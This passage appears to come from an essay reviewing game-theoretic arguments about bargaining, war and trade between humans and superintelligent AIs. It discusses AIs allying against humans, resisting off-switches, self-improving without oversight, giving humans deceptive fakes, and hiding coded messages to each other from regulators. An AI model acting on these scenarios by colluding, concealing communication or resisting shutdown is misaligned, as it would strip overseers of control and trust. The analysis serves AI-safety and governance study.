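Goldstein expects the balance of power between AIs and humans to keep moving in the AIs' favour. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may also learn to improve themselves. In the coalition model, this would raise the value of the AIs' alliance. If it rose from 10 to 11.5 while peace remained worth 12, the most that humans could get would fall from 2 to 0.5. Humans who expected this might prefer to switch the AIs off while they still could. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden jumps especially dangerous.

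Humans and AIs would probably negotiate over some things that themselves shift power, like the islands that Finland refused to cede. An AI becomes a little stronger in the next round of talks if humans let it improve itself even a little, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch.

Salib and Goldstein think trade can avoid this trap, because a growing AI still gains from dealing with humans. They admit that this no longer holds if an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and has no use for human labour. They write that "We are dead either way" if the first AIs considered for rights are already that strong. For weaker AIs, they recommend legal duties alongside the rights. An AI could lose its property or its right to trade if it improved itself without human oversight or spent its earnings on weapons or political influence. They also oppose giving AIs a right to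 copy themselves freely, because many coordinated copies might no longer need peace with humans.

### Whether humans can check what an AI promises

Ruthenis argues that humans can't take part fully in the bargain because they can't verify the other side's promises. If humans don't know how to specify their own values in a program, they can't tell whether a successor that the AIs propose would serve those values. An AI that had worked out how to do this could teach them, but that would add another claimant to the resources. If humans tried to force the solution out of it, it could give them a convincing fake.

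Humans' inability to hold an AI to its promises has a different effect from AIs' distrust of humans. Suppose again that h is 7, and A promises to let humans keep 2 if they help it against B. If humans can't enforce this promise, A can expect to keep all 7, so it has even more reason to leave B. Humans may then break up the AIs' alliance and gain nothing from it. They may still take the chance if they would otherwise get nothing. If they can still switch off both AIs, they would probably do better to use that power than to rely on A's word.

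Humans may also find it hard to learn how strong the AIs are. Goldstein notes that a multiple-choice test score can't be converted into a chance of winning a war, and that neither side has an earlier AI–human war to learn from. If both sides overrate their chances, there may be no split that both prefer to war, as when A and B were each sure of winning. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI abilities, and AIs that analyse evidence in ways similar to people.

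### Landmarks that AIs and humans may not share

Ruthenis thinks AIs might also agree with each other without talking. Two criminals who know each other well may invent the same alibi when questioned separately, while a third whom they hardly know tells a different story. Superintelligent AIs would be like the first two because, in Ruthenis's view, good reasoners come to think alike. That is a strong assumption about systems with different goals and training, and even if A and B reasoned identically, they would not know from this which of them should get 7.

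Goldstein makes a more limited claim about focal points and how far a war between AIs and humans would spread. Human enemies have often limited their wars by stopping at a shoreline or not using gas. Each side could recognise the limit, and each had something to lose if the other ignored it. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return. They may also run in data centres inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill many people.

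Goldstein illustrates the problem with a stag hunt in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. Limiting the war is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other, so a shared focal point could determine which one the two sides reach.

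Humans might be able to create such landmarks. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a list of what an attacker would lose for each attack. For AIs, the list might pair each human city with a particular computing cluster. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that its border could serve as a limit. These measures could make a war less destructive. But they might also make A and B more willing to start one, since the fear of an unlimited war lowers what they expect from fighting and raises the share they would leave to humans.

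Salib and Goldstein partly answer the verification problem for ordinary trade, since a court can check whether an AI has delivered a vaccine without understanding the AI's goals. They would also require AIs to record how they use computing power and to share copies of their weights with regulators, and would not give them broad privacy rights. These measures would make it harder for A to trade honestly with humans while planning an attack with B, but regulators would still have to recognise the plan. Ruthenis expects superintelligent AIs to hide messages to each other in slightly unusual phrasing or programming style that humans would not notice.
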